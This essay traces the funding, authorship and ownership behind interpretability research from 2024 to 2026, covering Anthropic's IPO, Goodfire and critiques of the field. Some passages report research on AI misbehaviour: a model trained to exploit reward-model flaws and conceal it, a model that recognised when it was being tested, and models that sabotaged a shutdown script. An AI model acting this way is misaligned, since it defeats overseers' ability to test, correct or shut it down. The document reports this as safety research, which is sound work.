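Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still occur. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their directions must overlap even if each neuron has a single clear meaning. Cammarata's evidence is strongest against the claim that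 networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, which was the main reason for replacing neurons with a learned dictionary.

The return to neurons also reopened the question of who deserved credit, since language researchers had linked individual neurons to grammar, sentiment and bias well before 2020. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged earlier work in 2026, placing their own in a "growing body of literature" and citing Geva's studies from 2021 and 2022 of what feed-forward layers do in language models.

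## Who pays for the work and who does it, 2024–2026

The researchers who argued for a return to neurons in 2026 worked at two companies, Goodfire and Anthropic. A few years earlier, many newcomers to the field had relied on grants from effective altruists. The author list of a large joint paper gives a rough idea of how far the field has shifted from grants toward companies.

### The authors of a joint review

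Sharkey and 28 co-authors published their review of the field's open problems in a journal in September 2025. The table sorts all 29 by listed employer. The last column counts authors whose group had by then received a grant from Open Philanthropy or the Longtermism Fund.

| Employer | Authors | Where they worked | Authors in groups with a known grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | Anthropic (3), Google DeepMind (2), Goodfire, Leap Laboratories | 0 |
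| Universities | 9 | MIT (3), Northeastern (2), Harvard, Tel Aviv, Melbourne, King's College London with Imperial College | 3 |
| Non-profits and other research groups | 13 | Apollo Research (6), Decode Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, MATS, METR, Pr(AI)²R, Timaeus | 10 |

The university authors in the last column are David Bau and Eric Todd at Northeastern and Martin Wattenberg at Harvard. The other ten worked at Apollo, EleutherAI, FAR AI, MATS and Atticus Geiger's group, Pr(AI)²R. These thirteen are 45% of the authors. That is a minimum, since some of the remaining groups may also have had grants. But a grant to a group didn't necessarily pay a particular author or fund the review.

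The result also depends heavily on Apollo, which organised the review and supplied six of the authors. Without those six, the list has seven people at companies, nine at universities and seven elsewhere, and the share with a known grant falls to 30%. Nobody on the list worked at OpenAI, although it has an interpretability team. Few came from the language research community that had studied models' internals since 2016. Jeff Wu, one of the three Anthropic authors, did his part before he joined the company.

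Classifying researchers by their current employer can also obscure earlier support. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy count as company researchers because they work at Google DeepMind, but both received effective altruist grants before joining. Sharkey led the review while at Apollo and has since moved to Goodfire. If many people follow the same path, effective altruists will have paid for part of the companies' workforce, but the companies' accounts will not show it.

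### The companies' money

Anthropic's revenue has grown too fast for philanthropy to matter much to its budget. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It still made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, so investors were covering much of its spending.

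The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion before it sold shares to the public (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). People connected with effective altruism led two early rounds that came to $704 million, or about 0.5% of that total. The percentage understates the importance of those rounds, because Anthropic had to raise its first $124 million before it could raise the rest. But Anthropic no longer needs money from those investors to pay its interpretability researchers.

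Google, one of the world's largest companies, pays for Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. In 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Few university groups could have afforded this, but they can use the autoencoders for free.

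OpenAI kept a smaller programme going after Olah left. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues there trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detected a quotation mark and another recorded whether it was single or double. A later attention head found the opening mark and copied its type. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models are very inefficient to train, so the method doesn't yet explain the models people use.

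Goodfire is the clearest case of private investors paying for interpretability itself. It raised $50 million in April 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals led to about $16.6 million in awards across all four of its subjects. Goodfire may not have spent all the money it raised, and its investors expect a return. It sells its methods to companies that want to debug their models and works with biologists who want to know what a model trained on genetic data has learned, and both groups can find this work useful whether or not they worry about human extinction.

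### What access to a company's models allows

Companies offer researchers salaries and access to commercial models. Anyone can read the weights of an open model, but outsiders can usually only send text to Anthropic's Claude models and read the replies.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team had played at OpenAI. Marks helped run the larger game at Anthropic after moving there from Bau's laboratory.

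The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, a second network that rates answers during training. They also taught it about flaws the reward model supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The trained model exploited these flaws but normally did not acknowledge doing so. Four teams who did not know any of this then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

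Three of the four teams succeeded. They could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, and some of them used sparse autoencoders to find features related to the reward model. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. The experiment can't show how much access to the internals contributed by itself, because there were only four teams and the successful ones could also search the training data, which was very effective. It does show that outside auditors who could only chat with a model would be at a serious disadvantage.

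Anthropic's researchers can also study how a commercial model reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues replaced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more interpretable substitute and traced how its features affected one another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, then ones for Austin. When the researchers used activation patching on the intermediate step, replacing the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose which successes to present.

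Two months later Anthropic released code for applying the method to small open models, and Decode Research built a website for exploring the results. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but they can't repeat the original experiments on Claude.

### Shared equipment for universities

Universities also have trouble running the largest open models, which don't fit on the computers most laboratories own. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the combined memory of ten high-end processors with 80 gigabytes each. Interpretability researchers also need memory for the activations.

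The National Deep Inference Fabric, Bau's publicly funded platform, keeps large models running on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or replace and sends it to the server. The server runs the model, makes the changes and returns the results, which is enough for activation patching. Many people can use the same copy of the model because each experiment changes only the activations, not the stored weights.

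This is public infrastructure that doesn't depend on effective altruists or a company's approval. But researchers can use it only with models whose developers have released the weights, so it can't replace access to Claude or GPT.

### What Anthropic's founders say about effective altruism

Anthropic's founders have recently distanced themselves from effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* that she didn't identify with that terminology and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term".

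Some effective altruists found this misleading. A post on the EA Forum that month, *Anthropic Is Not Being Consistently Candid About Their Connection to EA*, pointed out that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. His early pledge is better evidence of what he thought at the time than a remark his sister made more than a decade later, though it is up to each person whether they identify with a movement.

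Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has described an even earlier interest. When he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride to an event discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Kaplan finished his doctorate in 2009, so they were probably discussing effective altruism's central idea before the movement had a name. That makes it hard to say whether effective altruism influenced the two men or attracted them because they already agreed with it.

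### Who owns and controls Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the papers it needed to sell shares to the public. In such a filing, a US company has to disclose its large shareholders and the holdings of its directors and senior managers, so it gives firmer evidence of who owns Anthropic than interviews do. But it doesn't list every small investor or show which movements the owners belong to.

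Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Olah, who leads interpretability research, had 242.9 million before the sale, slightly more than Dario Amodei, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei could also vote 4.6 million shares that belonged to donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity. Each founder had 3.6% or 3.7% of the main class of stock. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Amazon and Google would each own more than 5% of the company.

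Control is less evenly spread than ownership. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes two special shares:

- A share held jointly by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that come before shareholders.
- A share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust lets its trustees choose the majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

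Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

Several of the people involved have close ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei's declared holding includes options and stock belonging to her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, is a former managing director of GiveWell. In 2023 Anthropic named the trust's first members, including Zach Robinson, then head of the American charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

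Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, still owned part of Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that puts the expected value of his investment in the billions. He had attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. He told the newspaper that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested to promote safety. He has also said on social media that Anthropic and AI in general are moving too fast for society to control, which suggests that he doesn't direct the company.

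There are too many of these ties to be a coincidence, but they are ties between individuals. No effective altruist organisation holds a controlling vote, and the founders can ignore the movement's donors if they disagree.

The filing is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic uses the phrase "Company Purpose", meaning developing AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times in 318 pages, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns that advanced AI could pose existential risks. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

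### Money moving the other way

Anthropic's staff may soon give the effective altruism movement far more than its donors ever gave to interpretability. The founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, and KSL values the promised shares at $112 billion at the public offering price. Olah kept about 239.5 million shares, including options, after selling a few. At $83 each they were worth just under $20 billion, so his part of the promise would be nearly $16 billion. That is about four times what Coefficient Giving said in 2025 it had directed to all its causes since it began.

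Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic will add up to three for each one they give. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. After interviewing employees and charities, TechCrunch expected much of the money to go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety.

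The sums depend on the share price and on people keeping their promises. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of the money. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares in its own charitable fund, whose first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Even so, a non-profit that studies interpretability in 2028 may well be funded by Anthropic's success. An outside group might find it awkward to criticise Anthropic's research if its donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares.

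### Doubts among safety researchers

Some people in the AI safety community were losing confidence in interpretability while investors were becoming more interested in it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety in France, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on LessWrong in August 2023. He went through the ways interpretability might make AI safer and argued that other methods could provide most of the same benefits more easily. To study deception, for example, researchers could set up situations that tempt a model to deceive and watch what it does. He thought that interpretability could create a false sense of security, and that too many junior safety researchers were choosing it. He considered its ability to attract talented people to AI safety one of the better arguments for it.

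His advice to watch behaviour works less well if a model can detect when it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations related to being in a test. When they suppressed these, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, so behavioural tests alone would have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. The researchers still needed behavioural tests to measure the difference, which supports combining them with the study of a model's internals.

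Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy has funded. He and Hiscott compared neural networks to the weather and the brain, where large patterns come from so many small interactions that tracing each one explains little. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to understand, and they doubted that anyone could write one for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters without leaving out what matters.

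Hendrycks and Hiscott took one of their examples from Google DeepMind, where researchers spent months in 2023 studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers found attention heads that picked out the letter of the right answer, but their account of those heads worked only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with other labels. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to start from patterns across many neurons, as in representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop, so he had a stake in the comparison. The argument from complexity is also weaker against partial explanations, which can still be useful, just as a doctor can treat a heart without tracing every cell in it.

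Nanda's doubts mattered most in practice because he ran a large team. In September 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability, which he had once dreamed of, was probably dead. That December his team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommended that researchers start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first, turning to the model's internals only if simpler methods fail.

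That July, Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan investigated why some models in earlier experiments had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished their work. The sabotage had looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The two researchers read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini model and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. This was useful safety research, but it involved no examination of neurons and would not count as mechanistic interpretability under any technical definition. A team can therefore keep its name and budget while doing less mechanistic interpretability.

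Others still hope to explain models fully. Gao answered Nanda's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that a deep understanding of models would be worth the wait and that results such as his sparse circuits showed progress. Dario Amodei had written in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

### Would the support disappear?

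Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that interpretability researchers could lose their support if the AI safety community lost interest in the subject. Prominent members of that community became somewhat less enthusiastic over the next two years, which provides a partial test of the warning.

Funding for interpretability continued. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in February 2025, and several of the 21 subjects on its list involved looking inside models. Google DeepMind kept its interpretability team but changed what it worked on. Goodfire raised most of its money after the criticisms by Segerie and by Hendrycks and Hiscott appeared. The US government was already paying for Bau's platform.

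This is weaker evidence than it seems, because effective altruist funders never withdrew. If they did, MATS and small non-profits would have to find other donors quickly. Professors such as Bau and Wattenberg have salaries and could apply elsewhere for funding, though they might take on fewer students. Goodfire would depend on whether customers found its methods useful, and Google DeepMind's team on whether its managers did.

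Anthropic is harder to classify. It doesn't need grants, but its founders have defended interpretability mainly as a way to make AI safe, and they hold a majority of the shareholder vote. If they came to share Nanda's doubts, the company could move its researchers to other work much faster than a foundation could wind down its grants. Olah is one of the seven founders, so he would have a say in that decision.
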